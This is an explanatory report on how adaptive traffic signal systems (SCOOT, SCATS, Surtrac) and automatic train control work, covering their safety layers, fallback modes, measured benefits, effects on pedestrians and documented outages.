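# Adaptive traffic signals and automatic train control: what decades of automatic operation show about rule-based and learned control

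## What does it mean for traffic lights and trains to run without human approval?

Adaptive traffic signals and automatic train control operate road junctions and railways from moment to moment without a person approving each action. Adaptive signals lengthen or shorten green lights according to the traffic that sensors detect. Automatic train control keeps trains apart, brakes a train that goes too fast or too far, and on some metros does all the driving with no staff on board. Engineers began using computers to control street signals in the 1960s, and automatic driving on metros dates from the end of that decade.

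No one could approve each decision in a city's adaptive signal system, because there are too many. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) calculated the number of decisions for a network of 50 junctions in *SCOOT*, the report that introduced the British adaptive system of that name. If each junction has three stages (a stage is the part of the cycle when one set of traffic movements has green) and the cycle takes 90 seconds, the computer must decide about 6,000 times an hour whether to change a light early, on schedule or late. People instead approve the procedure for making these decisions, the limits on that procedure, and the equipment that carries out the decisions.

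### Open and closed loops

In a closed loop, a controller measures a system and uses the result to choose its next action, without a person approving each one. A household thermostat works this way. The World Road Association (PIARC)'s *Urban Traffic Control* explains that the first computer-run signals had no feedback from the street. Engineers worked out plans from old traffic counts, and the computer played them back by time of day and day of the week. This open-loop method is called fixed-time control.

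A fixed-time plan sets the cycle (the time for one full round of the lights), the split (the share of the cycle that each traffic movement gets as green) and the offset (the timing of one junction's cycle relative to its neighbour's). Nobody approves the individual light changes under such a plan either, but an engineer has set them all in advance, so next Tuesday's rush hour will get the same timings as last Tuesday's. Adaptive control gives up that predictability to respond to current traffic.

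Vehicle-actuated signals use detectors at a single junction to extend the green light according to traffic, up to a maximum. Adaptive signal control continually changes the timings in response to measured traffic, usually across a network of junctions whose signals must be coordinated.

Using live traffic measurements to control signals did not help at first. Some early systems used the measurements to pick the nearest match from a library of ready-made plans, and later ones computed new plans from current counts. The British government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999) reports that neither method worked as well as changing plans by the clock, and that the frequent switching often disrupted traffic. SCOOT and similar systems make small, frequent adjustments instead of switching between plans. A badly designed feedback system can therefore do worse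 than one with no feedback, and this was true decades before anyone proposed machine learning for traffic signals.

### Driving, protecting and supervising trains

"Automatic train" can mean several things, because a railway can automate some jobs without the others. Signalling shows whether the line ahead is clear. Its central part is the interlocking, equipment that prevents signals and points (the movable rails where tracks join) from being set for conflicting train movements. Automatic train protection (ATP) enforces safe speed and distance, by braking if necessary. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. Automatic train supervision (ATS) regulates the service, for instance by holding a train at a platform to even out the gaps between trains. Automatic train control (ATC) means protection, operation and supervision together.

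The industry sorts the combinations into grades of automation, from 0 to 4.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What staff on the train do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automatic protection or driving | Drive on sight, like a tram driver in street traffic |
| 1 | Protects | Drive, with the equipment ready to brake |
| 2 | Protects, and drives between stations | Sit in the cab, start the train and take over after a fault |
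| 3 | Protects and drives, with no driver in the cab | Travel as attendants, who see to the doors and to emergencies |
| 4 | Runs the train unattended | Nothing: no staff need be aboard, as on Shanghai's Pujiang Line |

The step from grade 1 to grade 2 automates the driver's routine work, while the step from grade 3 to grade 4 removes the last trained person within reach of the passengers. That person's absence matters most when something has already gone wrong.

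### Two layers

Control systems for roads and railways developed much the same structure. An optimising layer calculates what is efficient, such as which street should get more green time or which train should go first. A separate safety layer limits what the optimising layer may do, and does not itself optimise for efficiency.

At a junction under SCOOT, the central computer sends an instruction down the line. Equipment at the roadside interprets it, acts on it, and replies with either a confirmation or a fault report. The roadside controller then works a set of switches that put voltage on the lamps. American practice adds a conflict monitor in the same cabinet, a separate device that forces a safe display if the lights would show conflicting greens. Balke, Sunkari and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic Signal Program Handbook*, a guide for the US Federal Highway Administration, list the faults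 that it detects:

- voltage on the lamps of conflicting movements
- missing voltage on the circuits that feed a set of lamps
- bad operating voltages inside the controller

If any of these occurs, the monitor uses relays to switch the junction's lamps from normal running to flashing. In the newest cabinets, the monitoring units also compare the controller's commands with what the lamp circuits did.

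The conditions on this short list are all electrical. The monitor receives no traffic counts, so it would never trip if an optimiser gave a side street too little green time all afternoon or let a queue grow back through the next junction. Because the monitor checks so few conditions, it is far easier to test than an optimiser with thousands of possible states. But it protects road users against little besides conflicting greens and electrical faults. Protection from bad timings has to come mainly from limits that engineers write into the controller and the optimiser.

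On a railway, the safety layer consists of the interlocking and train protection. Supervision software can request any route, but the interlocking will reject one that conflicts with a route already in use. Even if automatic driving runs a train late or with a jolt, train protection will still brake it before it passes its limit. It therefore matters which layer uses machine learning. The phrase "AI-controlled trains" covers both a learned optimiser above an intact safety layer and a learned interlocking, which are different proposals.

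When the system detects a fault, the safety layer puts it into a safe state that its designers chose in advance. For a junction this is normally flashing red, and the *Traffic Signals Manual* from the Texas transport department (TxDOT) calls for only all-red flash after a malfunction. For a railway, the safe state is stopped trains. Both states are only relatively safe, because drivers still cross the junction by their own judgement and a stopped train may be full of people in a tunnel.

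The dangerous faults are those that never trigger the safe state. Railway engineers call a fault that removes protection a wrong-side failure, which the *Event Notification Quick Reference Guide* from ARTC, the Australian track operator, defines as the failure of a fail-safe system into an unsafe condition. *Wrong side signalling failure at Wingfield*, from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes one in Derbyshire on 26 October 2022. An empty passenger train running on green signals at 110 mph unexpectedly met a red one and could not stop in time. Commenting on RAIB's *Two trains in the same signal section at South Wingfield, Derbyshire* (2023), the Chief Inspector, Andrew Hall, compared the incident with the fatal collision at Clapham Junction in 1988, a collision at Waterloo in 2017 and a derailment at Dalwhinnie in 2021. In each case, a signal that should have been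 red was not, because testing had missed a fault introduced into the wiring. The weak point in all four was human work on the safety layer, not a poor choice by an optimiser.

### "Adaptive" does not mean "learned"

A rule-based controller follows a decision procedure that engineers wrote, even if it optimises and adapts. A learned controller follows one fitted to data or simulated experience. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, is the usual method in research on traffic signals.

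Adaptive systems such as SCOOT follow written rules, but they are easy to mistake for learned control because nobody chooses their exact timings. The timings a SCOOT junction will show at five o'clock today may never have occurred before, but engineers wrote everything that produces them, including the model that predicts queues, the measure of delay to minimise and the size of each permitted change. They also set the target of keeping the busiest junction at a degree of saturation of about 90 per cent, meaning that the traffic flow on an approach is about 90 per cent of the most that its green time can pass. According to the Traffic Advisory Leaflet, the core software is the same in every installation, and local engineers calibrate its traffic model to their own streets, so two cities will see different lights from the same procedure. If each city had instead trained a controller on its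 own traffic, the procedures themselves would differ, and an engineer could not look up the rule that made a light change in either one.

SCOOT blurs the line between rule-based and learned control a little. It keeps a running profile of how traffic arrives on each street, blending new measurements into old ones, and versions since the 1990s can use historical data to fill in for a broken detector. This is learning from data in a loose sense, but the data change only the estimate of the traffic, while the rule that turns that estimate into green time stays as written.

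Product names are a poor guide to whether a system uses learned control. TRL Software's *SCOOT* page lists the current version as "8AI", which the company describes as artificial intelligence combined with real-time adaptive control, able to predict congestion. The company does not explain which part, if any, it fitted to data. Replacing the old optimiser with a learned one would be a much larger change than feeding it a learned forecast.

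### What people still do

Adaptive control mainly replaced the clerical work of updating signal timings. Fixed-time plans lose about 3 per cent of their benefit a year as traffic patterns shift, so someone has to count the cars again and recalculate the timings. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet cites an estimate of 30 person-years to update the plans for Toronto. SCOOT, an adaptive system, removes the need for this work and needs no full-time operator.

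People still set the limits within which the system runs. Hunt and colleagues describe engineers who divide a town into areas and fix the shortest and longest cycle for each. The short limit, typically 30 or 40 seconds, gives pedestrians time to cross, and the long one, 90 to 120 seconds, prevents very long reds. Engineers can also switch off parts of the optimiser. Their report recommends introducing the system in stages, as is common with software today. A new installation starts on a fixed-time plan, without optimisation, while staff check the traffic model against the street. Staff can then turn on split optimisation one junction at a time, followed by the optimisation of offsets and cycle times.

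Some of the settings reflect policy more than engineering. A traffic manager can weight the calculation in favour of streets with many buses, or set a threshold beyond which the signals hold traffic back from a sensitive area. When the optimiser then lengthens one queue to keep another short, it is applying a priority that a person set.

People still have to install and repair the detectors SCOOT depends on, which are usually wire loops in the road surface. Fault reports can go straight to the maintenance contractor even when the control room is empty. People can also override the normal signal timing. A fire station can have a button that gives its engines a series of green lights along a set route, and staff can return the network to fixed-time plans. On a grade 4 metro, the work moves from the train to control rooms and depots, and someone still has to get to a train that will not move.

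### Half a century of use

According to Hunt and colleagues, about 250 computerised urban traffic control systems were running worldwide by the start of the 1980s, most of them still on fixed-time plans. Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory had begun research on SCOOT in 1973. Its main rival, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS), dates from 1975 according to its owner, the New South Wales government, though PIARC says it was developed in the late 1970s.

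The figures for current use are undated and come from the owners, who sell these systems. According to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are* page, SCATS "has been installed" at more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities and 33 countries, though some of these might no longer use it. TRL Software claims over 350 towns and cities for SCOOT, compared with over 170 in the 1999 government leaflet. By these counts, SCOOT is used in more places, but TRL Software gives no count of junctions, so it is unclear which system runs more of them.

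Full automation of metros began in 1981, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). At the end of 2023, fully automated (grade 4) lines ran for 2,279 km in 60 cities, up from 13 cities in 2000, and made up 11 per cent of the world's metro length. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and expected the total to triple by 2023 if confirmed projects kept to plan, but it slightly more than doubled. The other 89 per cent of metro length includes grade 2 lines, where the train drives itself while an operator sits in the cab, because UITP leaves them out of the automated total.

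## How do SCOOT, SCATS and Surtrac decide when the lights change?

An adaptive signal system decides many times an hour, at each junction, whether to end a green light or extend it slightly. SCOOT forecasts queues and makes small changes to the running timing plan. SCATS measures how much of the last green went unused and takes many of its settings from tables that engineers have filled in. Surtrac, a newer system from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, computes a new schedule for approaching vehicles as often as once a second. All three are rule-based controllers, but they differ greatly in how much the computer has to work out.

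### SCOOT: forecasting the queue

SCOOT detects cars with wire loops. Hunt and colleagues placed each loop at the upstream end of a street, ideally just past the previous set of signals, so that cars cross it well before they reach the stop line. A loop at the stop line could not count the queue, because the first car to stop at a red light would sit on it and the cars behind would not reach it. If stationary cars cover the upstream loop, the street is nearly full and the queue may soon block the previous junction.

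The computer uses data from each loop to build a cyclic flow profile, a histogram of how much traffic crosses the loop in each part of the signal cycle. Signals release cars in bunches, called platoons, so many profiles have a hump at about the same point in every cycle. The next signal can then turn green as the platoon arrives. Where the profile is flat, for instance because a lot of traffic joins from side roads, coordinating the signals brings little benefit, however heavy the traffic is.

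The computer then uses the profile to predict the queue at the stop line. It estimates when cars will arrive from the average time they take to drive there from the loop, and adds those due to arrive on red to the back of the queue. When the light turns green, the queue drains at a preset rate called the saturation flow. Suppose ten cars are waiting, one leaves every two seconds, and a new one arrives every five seconds. The queue shrinks by 0.3 cars a second, so it takes about 33 seconds of green to clear.

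Such a forecast can easily be wrong, since a car may park or turn off before it reaches the lights. SCOOT therefore includes some cross-checks. If cars are regularly standing on the loop before the predicted queue reaches it, the model is probably underestimating the queue.

SCOOT adds up the average predicted queues across the area into a single performance index and searches for timings that minimise it. The index would be zero if every vehicle met only green lights. Engineers can also add a penalty for each time a vehicle has to stop, and another for the time that a queue covers a loop. Counting each stop as about 20 seconds of delay would roughly minimise fuel consumption but slightly increase delay. Hunt and colleagues set the stop penalty much lower because their main aim was to shorten journeys.

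Three separate routines, called optimisers, then adjust the timings. The Traffic Advisory Leaflet gives the size of their steps:

| Optimiser | When it runs | Size of one change | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Before every change of stage | 1 to 4 seconds | Lowest saturation on the junction's most saturated approach |
| Offset | Once a cycle at each junction | 4 seconds | Lowest performance index on the adjoining streets |
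| Cycle time | Every 5 minutes, or every 2½ when cycle times are rising fast | 4, 8 or 16 seconds | About 90 per cent saturation at the busiest junction |

A few seconds before each stage is due to change, SCOOT's split optimiser compares changing it early, on time or late. Most of any adjustment is temporary, and a smaller part goes into the stored plan. One odd cycle therefore has little lasting effect, but a lasting shift in traffic can completely revise the splits within several minutes.

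The offset optimiser makes a similar three-way comparison, moving all of a junction's stage changes together. The comparison covers only the streets that connect the junction to its neighbours. Hunt and colleagues found that SCOOT consistently reached the best offset for each of these small areas. They thought the whole network would then probably be close to its best timing too, but could not establish this.

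A longer cycle lets more traffic through because every change of lights wastes a few seconds while one stream stops and another gets moving. If a junction loses 10 seconds a cycle, a 40-second cycle leaves 75 per cent of the time usable and a 120-second cycle leaves 92 per cent. SCOOT's cycle optimiser lengthens the cycle when the busiest junction in a group goes above 90 per cent saturation and shortens it when every junction is below that, within minimum and maximum lengths set by engineers. Because the group shares one cycle, quiet junctions can end up with a long cycle because of a single busy one. SCOOT can reduce this effect by running a quiet junction at exactly half the common cycle, which engineers call double cycling.

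In the 50-junction example, the split optimiser alone makes 6,000 decisions an hour (150 stage changes per cycle × 40 cycles an hour). In the early trials, about two-thirds of split decisions left the timing unchanged. At that rate, roughly 1,000 stage changes an hour would move earlier and 1,000 would move later. Offsets add another 2,000 decisions an hour (50 junctions × 40 cycles).

Each of these decisions has little effect, which Hunt and colleagues counted as a safeguard against bad data. If a loop on an empty side street fails in a way that looks like constant heavy traffic, a system that switches between whole plans could select one that gives the side street far too much green. It could then keep that plan for ten minutes or more, because each switch disrupts traffic and takes that long to produce a net benefit. In SCOOT, the first wrong decision moves the change of lights by at most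 four seconds, and only part of that carries over to the next cycle. The software usually identifies and ignores the faulty loop before the timings have drifted far.

This safeguard depends on the software detecting the fault. Making only small changes limits how fast the timings can go wrong, but the changes can add up. If the software missed the fault, SCOOT would keep adjusting the splits step by step, as it does when traffic really changes, until it reached the preset minimum green times.

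Engineers fix the order of SCOOT's stages in advance, and can schedule a different order for a particular time of day. Hunt and colleagues considered letting the computer choose the order, but the calculation was complex, and they thought accidents might increase if drivers could not predict which movement would go next.

### SCATS: measuring unused green

SCATS has its loops at the other end of the street, in each lane just behind the stop line. McCann, in *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin*, describes how the city council there runs the system at more than 750 junctions. A loop in this position cannot detect a platoon that is still on its way. It can record how closely the cars followed one another during the green that has just ended, and SCATS uses this to calculate the degree of saturation (DS):

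DS = (g − (T − n × t)) / g

Here g is the green time, T is the total time the loop was empty between vehicles, n is the number of vehicles, and t is the average empty time per vehicle when the lane is carrying its highest recorded flow. Some gap between cars is unavoidable, and n × t is the total of those gaps. The rest of T is wasted green time.

Suppose 16 cars cross during a 40-second green, the loop is empty for a total of 26 seconds, and t is 1 second. The unavoidable gaps total 16 seconds, so the other 10 empty seconds were wasted. The lane therefore used 30 of its 40 seconds, giving a DS of 75 per cent. If 22 cars cross and the loop is empty for only 20 seconds, the formula gives 42/40, or 105 per cent. A value above 100 per cent means that the cars followed one another more closely than they did at the recorded maximum flow.

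SCATS sets t automatically by recording the highest flow in each lane and the spacing at that moment, and it updates both if it measures a higher flow. It also raises an alarm if a lane's highest flow on a given day falls too far below the record, which could indicate a faulty loop. Akçelik (1997), in *Fundamental Traffic Variables in Adaptive Control and the SCATS DS Parameter*, tested the measure against queue models built from surveys in Melbourne and judged it sound, though he did not examine how SCATS uses it in operation.

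To set the splits, SCATS can choose from a table of plans that engineers have prepared. It predicts each approach's saturation under each plan by proportion. In McCann's example, an approach has 50 per cent of the cycle and is 67 per cent saturated. A plan that gave it 55 per cent of the cycle would reduce its saturation to 67 × 50/55, or 61 per cent. SCATS selects the plan under which the most saturated approach has the lowest saturation.

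Engineers can instead let SCATS shift small amounts of time directly between phases. McCann describes a junction where one phase has 56 per cent of the cycle and is 82 per cent saturated, while the other has 44 per cent and is 70 per cent saturated. Moving 3 per cent of the cycle from the second phase to the first gives saturations of 78 and 75 per cent, the most even result available, so SCATS makes that change. In this mode it works much like SCOOT's split optimiser, but it uses data from the last cycle rather than a forecast of the next.

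SCATS also uses saturation to set the cycle time, following a line that engineers draw to relate the two. One group of Dublin junctions has a 100-second cycle at 88 per cent saturation and a 120-second cycle at 96 per cent, so a reading of 90 per cent gives a cycle of 105 seconds. In McCann's example, SCATS also took earlier demand into account and only shortened the cycle from 114 seconds to 112. Above 100 seconds, only traffic on the main road can lengthen the cycle, and the main road receives all the extra time.

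SCATS also changes which junctions work together. Junctions within a small group, called a subsystem, always share a cycle. Neighbouring subsystems can join, or "marry", to let traffic flow along a whole road, and "divorce" when the reason for joining has gone. Engineers can make a marriage permanent, or make it depend on traffic passing a threshold or on the two groups' cycle times coming within 10 seconds of each other. SCATS checks these conditions every cycle. In *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills*, an article from the Australian transport professionals' body AITPM, a practitioner says his team tries to base such changes on defined traffic conditions rather than the time of day.

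For married groups, SCATS then picks a set of offsets by a weighted vote. In McCann's example, 1,250 vehicles an hour are heading into the city and 810 are heading out. Engineers have given the inbound plan a weight of 100 for inbound traffic and 0 for outbound, so it scores 100 × 1,250, or 125,000. The balanced plan has a weight of 56 for each direction and scores 56 × 2,060, or 115,360, so the inbound plan wins. If engineers had set both of the balanced plan's weights to 61, it would have won on the same traffic. People also entered the offsets in each plan. Much of what looks like the system's judgement is therefore stored human judgement, which SCATS selects from using traffic counts.

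The roadside controller can end a green early on its own when traffic is light, or skip a phase that nobody is waiting for. The 1981 version of SCOOT could not skip a traffic stage.

### Surtrac: a new schedule every second

Surtrac plans the lights at each junction separately, without a central computer or a common cycle. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a small computer in the cabinet at each junction that receives counts from cameras or other detectors. The computer groups approaching vehicles into clusters, each a queue or a platoon, and treats each cluster as a job that has to pass through the junction without being split. Finding the order that causes the least total delay is then the same problem as scheduling jobs on a single machine in a factory.

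A simplified example shows how the decision to change the lights depends on timing. The main road has green, three cars are waiting on the side road, and a platoon of ten is approaching on the main road. Changing the lights takes 5 seconds, the side queue needs 6 seconds to clear, and the platoon needs 20.

If the platoon is 12 seconds away, serving the side road first causes less delay. The three side-road cars wait 5 seconds each and the platoon is held for 4 seconds, for a total of 55 vehicle-seconds. Letting the platoon through first would keep the side road waiting for 37 seconds, or 111 vehicle-seconds. If the platoon is only 4 seconds away, it is better to let it through first, because holding the main-road green causes 87 vehicle-seconds of delay, compared with 135 for serving the side road first.

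The number of possible orders grows very quickly with more clusters. Two approaches with ten clusters each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, even though cars on the same approach have to stay in order. Surtrac avoids checking them all by dropping partial schedules along the way. Whenever two have served the same clusters and ended on the same phase, it keeps the one with less delay. By Smith and colleagues' formula, the example then takes at most 484 steps. This shortcut can miss the best schedule, and Smith and colleagues describe the results as near-optimal. In the Pittsburgh pilot, Surtrac looked up to 120 seconds ahead at each junction.

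Each junction also sends its neighbours a forecast of the traffic it is about to release, so the next junction can plan for a group of vehicles before its own detectors pick them up. The forecast assumes that every junction will keep to its current schedule, which may change a second later. Small differences can then make neighbouring schedules swing back and forth, so the designers had to add a mechanism to damp this. Another mechanism changes phases sooner when a queue could soon fill a short street.

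The ordinary signal controller still enforces the minimum and maximum green times and the safe transitions between phases, although the pilot team raised the maximums so that Surtrac could choose longer greens. The scheduler sometimes has less than half a second to return a result. If the result is late, the software uses a default phase length that the scheduler has already calculated.

Surtrac plans rather than learns. It searches through possible schedules using a model of how traffic moves, acts on the first part of the best one, and then searches again with new measurements. As in SCOOT, data update only the estimates, such as the share of cars that turn at each junction, so the search procedure is the same after a year of operation. An engineer with the same inputs could rerun the search and see why one schedule was chosen over another. A controller trained by reinforcement learning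 would instead do most of its computation during training, before it controls any signals.

### How much delay do these systems save?

The 1981 report is still unusually informative because Hunt and colleagues compared SCOOT with strong fixed-time plans and published the results that went against them. They ran each system for about ten working days in central Glasgow and two parts of Coventry. Four instrumented cars drove with the traffic over sixteen set routes in each of four periods a day, and the researchers corrected for differences in traffic volume where the data allowed. In Glasgow, the council collected new traffic counts for the fixed-time plans and staff checked the new plans on the street, which left them in better order than most cities' plans.

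SCOOT controlled 40 junctions in the main Glasgow survey in 1979. It cut travel time by 7 per cent in off-peak hours and 6 per cent in the evening peak. Travel time rose by 1 per cent in the morning peak, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance. On the Foleshill Road in Coventry, which had nine sets of signals, travel time fell in every period, though the morning result was again not statistically significant. In Spon End, a quieter part of Coventry with 13 sets of signals, travel time did not change significantly at any time of day.

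Most junctions in Spon End improved, but two got so much worse that they cancelled out the gains. At one, SCOOT ran a right-turn stage in every cycle, though traffic needed it only in the morning peak, and journeys through the junction took about 15 per cent longer. At the other, staff had wrongly decided against double cycling, and evening journeys took 11 per cent longer. After the team corrected the settings, the first junction was about 2 per cent slower than under fixed-time control and the second was 3 per cent faster. In both cases the optimiser worked as designed, but within settings that people had chosen badly, and the size of the delays became clear only through a survey.

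The well-known figure of 12 per cent is the average saving in delay, meaning time lost at signals, over all three areas. In Glasgow, the percentage saving in total travel time was only about half the percentage saving in delay. The proportion was smaller still on the Foleshill Road, where a 27 per cent cut in delay reduced travel time by only 5½ per cent, because the signals are further apart and drivers spend more of the journey moving. The average also includes a saving of 5 per cent for Spon End, which the team estimated after correcting the two junctions, but this was not statistically significant. Counting it as zero hardly changes the average, which, weighted by the number of signals, falls from just under 13 per cent to just under 12.

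Later accounts were less complete. The 1995 edition of the Traffic Advisory Leaflet reports the 12 per cent saving in Glasgow and the 27 per cent saving on the Foleshill Road but omits Spon End. The 1999 edition gives the overall average and only one local result, from the Foleshill Road.

The measured benefit of an adaptive system can depend more on the fixed plans it is compared with than on which system is chosen. In Leicester, the traffic authorities replaced six-year-old fixed plans with newly calculated ones, and peak journey times fell by about 16 per cent. That is well over twice what SCOOT saved in Glasgow against good fixed plans. When a city compares a new adaptive system with neglected timings, part of the measured improvement could therefore have come from updating the fixed plans.

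This makes the larger savings that cities have reported hard to interpret. According to the 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet, SCOOT reduced delay by 14 per cent in Toronto and by 20 and 38 per cent in two parts of São Paulo, compared with the fixed plans already in use. Delay fell by 23 per cent in Worcester and 30 per cent in Southampton, but compared with uncoordinated signals. Toronto's 61 per cent reduction after a baseball game is more informative, because no fixed plan is likely to suit such an irregular surge. These surveys are more credible because they come from outside the original research team. But the leaflet was written to publicise SCOOT's advantages, and it gives neither the survey designs nor the margins of error.

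The evidence for SCATS has similar limits. ITS International's *SCATS study shows significant savings* reports a 28 per cent cut in travel time at 21 junctions on a major Sydney route, observed over one weekday. The study compared SCATS with a stand-in for a semi-adaptive fixed-time system, and the project began when the United Nations approached the state agency that then ran SCATS. Coordinated vehicle-actuated signals are harder to outperform than fixed plans because they already adjust the length of their green lights to suit the traffic. In simulation, adaptive control's advantage over them can disappear.

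Surtrac's main result is the largest of those with a published design. Smith and colleagues tested it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh's East Liberty district and found that travel time fell by 25.8 per cent and waiting time by 40.6 per cent. The comparable travel-time figure for Glasgow is 6 per cent, not 12.

The two trials differed too much to show that Surtrac is four times as good. The Pittsburgh team made its "before" runs in March 2012 and its "after" runs in June, with only three runs for each period of the day plus one on a Friday evening. The paper gives no test of statistical significance. Traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June, which if anything would have made Surtrac's results look worse.

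The old timings were also weaker than Glasgow's. Eight of the nine junctions had rush-hour plans from early 2011, in a district where redevelopment was changing the traffic, and ran without coordination for the rest of the day. The ninth had a single fixed plan that took no account of its neighbours. The pilot also gave that junction cameras and a network link, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the scheduling method there from the benefit of connecting the junction. The people who built the system also ran the test. Outside the midday period, four of the twelve test routes got worse on at least one measure.

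Adaptive control usually seems to reduce delay, a little where the existing timings are good or traffic is light, and more where the timings are old or demand is erratic.

### The people the index leaves out

All of these savings are for vehicles. SCOOT's performance index adds up vehicle queues, SCATS measures gaps between vehicles, and Surtrac minimises vehicle delay. The systems account for pedestrians mainly through constraints, such as the minimum time needed to cross. Critics therefore say that adaptive systems shorten drivers' journeys by making pedestrians wait longer.

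The most likely cause would be the cycle time. Suppose a crossing gives pedestrians one 10-second chance to start walking in each cycle. Someone who arrives at a random moment will wait 11 seconds on average with a 40-second cycle, and 50 seconds with a 120-second cycle. An optimiser that lengthens the cycle to get more cars through a busy junction therefore adds to the wait at every crossing tied to that cycle. The index does not include this added wait, so optimising the index better would not correct the problem.

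Defenders of adaptive control reply that fixed plans can have long cycles too, and may keep them after the rush has ended, whereas SCOOT shortens the cycle when traffic falls. Engineers can also set a lower maximum cycle length. Double cycling helps more directly, and Hunt and colleagues say it is particularly valuable at pedestrian crossings. In the example above, running the crossing on a 60-second cycle instead of a 120-second one would cut the average wait from 50 seconds to 21.

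The same change can help both drivers and pedestrians. At the second problem junction in Spon End, pedestrians pressing the button were holding up a major traffic movement. Double cycling shortened each interruption and would also have given pedestrians twice as many chances to cross.

These replies show that engineers can protect pedestrians, but they don't show that engineers generally do so. The Glasgow survey covered a shopping district with heavy foot traffic, where 29 junctions had pedestrian phases, but Hunt and colleagues measured only car journeys. Smith and colleagues did the same in East Liberty, and they listed quicker service for pedestrians who press the button among the improvements still in progress. Neither trial can therefore show whether pedestrians waited longer so that drivers could save time.

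## What goes wrong with networked traffic signals, and what limits the harm?

When a city's central traffic computer fails, the lights normally keep changing because the controller in each roadside cabinet continues with its own timings. The failure therefore mainly causes congestion, and drivers may notice only more red lights. Collisions become the greater concern when signals flash or go dark, because drivers then have to work out who goes first.

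### The fallback ladder

Signals have several levels of control. Each one is simpler than the level above it and depends on less equipment.

| Level | What decides who goes | What it needs | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central adaptive control | An optimiser using live traffic data | Central computer, data links, detectors, power | Congestion, if data or settings are wrong |
| Stored local plan | A timetable in the roadside controller | An accurate clock, power | Congestion, if the plan is out of date |
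| Isolated operation | The controller, ignoring neighbouring junctions | Power, usually detectors | Congestion from lost coordination |
| Flashing | Drivers, prompted by the flashing lights | Power | Collisions and congestion |
| Dark | Drivers, with no prompt at all | Nothing | Collisions and congestion |

*OGL traffic signal basics* (2023), a guide from MARC, the Kansas City area's regional planning body, describes controllers that store a schedule of coordinated plans and can also "run free", without coordination. The stored plans keep neighbouring junctions coordinated as long as their clocks are synchronised. When junctions run free, a group of vehicles released by one may reach the next during a red light.

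A failure can skip levels. A junction switches straight to flashing signals if it shows conflicting greens, and it goes dark at once if the power fails and it has no battery.

Adaptive control may also weaken the fixed plans a city falls back on, because a city with a working adaptive system has little reason to keep recalculating them. If a plan loses about 3 per cent of its benefit a year, one that nobody has updated for ten years will have lost about a quarter of its benefit by the time the city needs it.

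### When the central system fails

Montgomery County, Maryland, a suburb of Washington, lost central control of about 750 traffic lights in November 2009. According to the Washington Examiner's *Montgomery traffic light meltdown highlights age of system* (2009), the computer crashed just before midnight on 3 November, restarted, and crashed again by 3 a.m. Crews reconnected the last lights at 11 p.m. on 5 November. The lights stayed on throughout, but IEEE Spectrum's *Independent Computer Problems Snarl Commuter Travel In Washington, DC Area* reports that they did not switch to their rush-hour timings.

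The documented harm was congestion. Montgomery County's budget document *Traffic Signal System Modernization* (2014) records significant delays throughout the county for nearly two days. Officials said that safety was not at issue because the lights had stayed on, but neither account gives a crash count for those days.

Staff adjusted about 200 signals by hand, using reports from bus drivers and a traffic-spotting plane. With a retired contractor's help, they traced the fault to equipment more than 25 years old that connected the computer to the signals, and they replaced a part. The county's traffic engineering chief, Emil Wolanin, said it was not worth investigating why the equipment had failed.

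Many of Montgomery County's junctions apparently lacked a usable coordinated plan of their own to fall back on. The county's *ATMS Control* page describes a centre that controlled signals second by second. After the failure, crews installed backup equipment at 200 junctions so that those lights could keep to time without the central computer, and they planned to equip 200 more.

The signals failed again on 29 June 2010. NBC Washington's *Air Conditioner the Culprit in Traffic Signal Meltdown* (2010) attributes the failures, at about 750 junctions, to a leaking air conditioner that apparently cut power to the controlling computer, and reports that the signals returned to normal by 10 a.m. The county had already brought forward its replacement of the whole system after the first failure.

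On 8 July 2026, an outage on Telstra's national mobile network cut South Australia's traffic centre off from about 300 signals. InDaily's *Emergency calls, bill payments hit by Telstra outage* (2026) reports that the lights ran on standard timings, which may have delayed commuters, and that the centre regained contact the same day. South Australia uses SCATS, as a presentation on the SCATS training site shows, but the adaptive software did not cause the failure. TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* traces the outage to routine maintenance on a Telstra timing server, which went wrong because of an undocumented configuration change and a missed software update. The track operator ARTC stopped its trains because of the outage, while the traffic signals could keep working on local timings.

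Smaller SCATS failures have followed the same pattern. In Whangārei, New Zealand, a telecoms fault cut most of the links to the signals. An official told the Northern Advocate that each set would keep running independently, with slightly slower phasing. GovTech Review's *Server outage disrupted Hobart traffic system* describes a fault at a government data centre in Tasmania that disconnected SCATS from the lights in and around Hobart. In all these cases, the links or the hardware failed rather than the procedure for choosing timings. A learned optimiser using the same equipment would have lost contact with the signals too.

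### What a conflict monitor checks

A conflict monitor holds a table that records, for every pair of movements at the junction, whether both may go at once. Northbound and southbound traffic usually may, while northbound and eastbound traffic may not. The monitor measures the voltage on each lamp circuit to detect which lights are on, then checks them against the table. If a forbidden pair stays on for more than a fraction of a second, the monitor overrides the controller and switches all the signals at the junction to flashing.

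The monitor's table of signal pairs is small enough for people to check completely. A junction with 16 signal circuits has only 120 pairs, however many timings its optimiser can produce. Technicians can also test the monitor on a bench, away from the street, and WSDOT, Washington State's transport department, has a written procedure for this.

Engineers keep the monitor separate from the optimiser so that a single fault cannot both cause a dangerous display and stop the monitor from detecting it. Because the monitor measures lamp voltages, it can detect a conflict whether the cause is faulty software, a damaged switch or a short circuit. A city can also change its optimiser without changing the monitor's table.

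Not every signal has a separate monitor. FHWA, the US federal highway agency, allows other ways to prevent conflicts at some temporary signals, including a worker on site who operates the signals by hand and can step in if they malfunction.

The monitor relies on a table that people fill in, so if someone wrongly marks two crossing movements as compatible, it will allow both to have green. It also cannot check what drivers see. The *Knowledge Base* (2021) of Jefferson County, Colorado, explains that strong winds or a crash can turn a signal head so that it faces the wrong traffic. The monitor would not detect this because the voltages would still be normal.

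Bad timings and broken detectors do not trip the monitor either. The monitor also cannot keep the signals lit during a power cut, so they need batteries or a generator.

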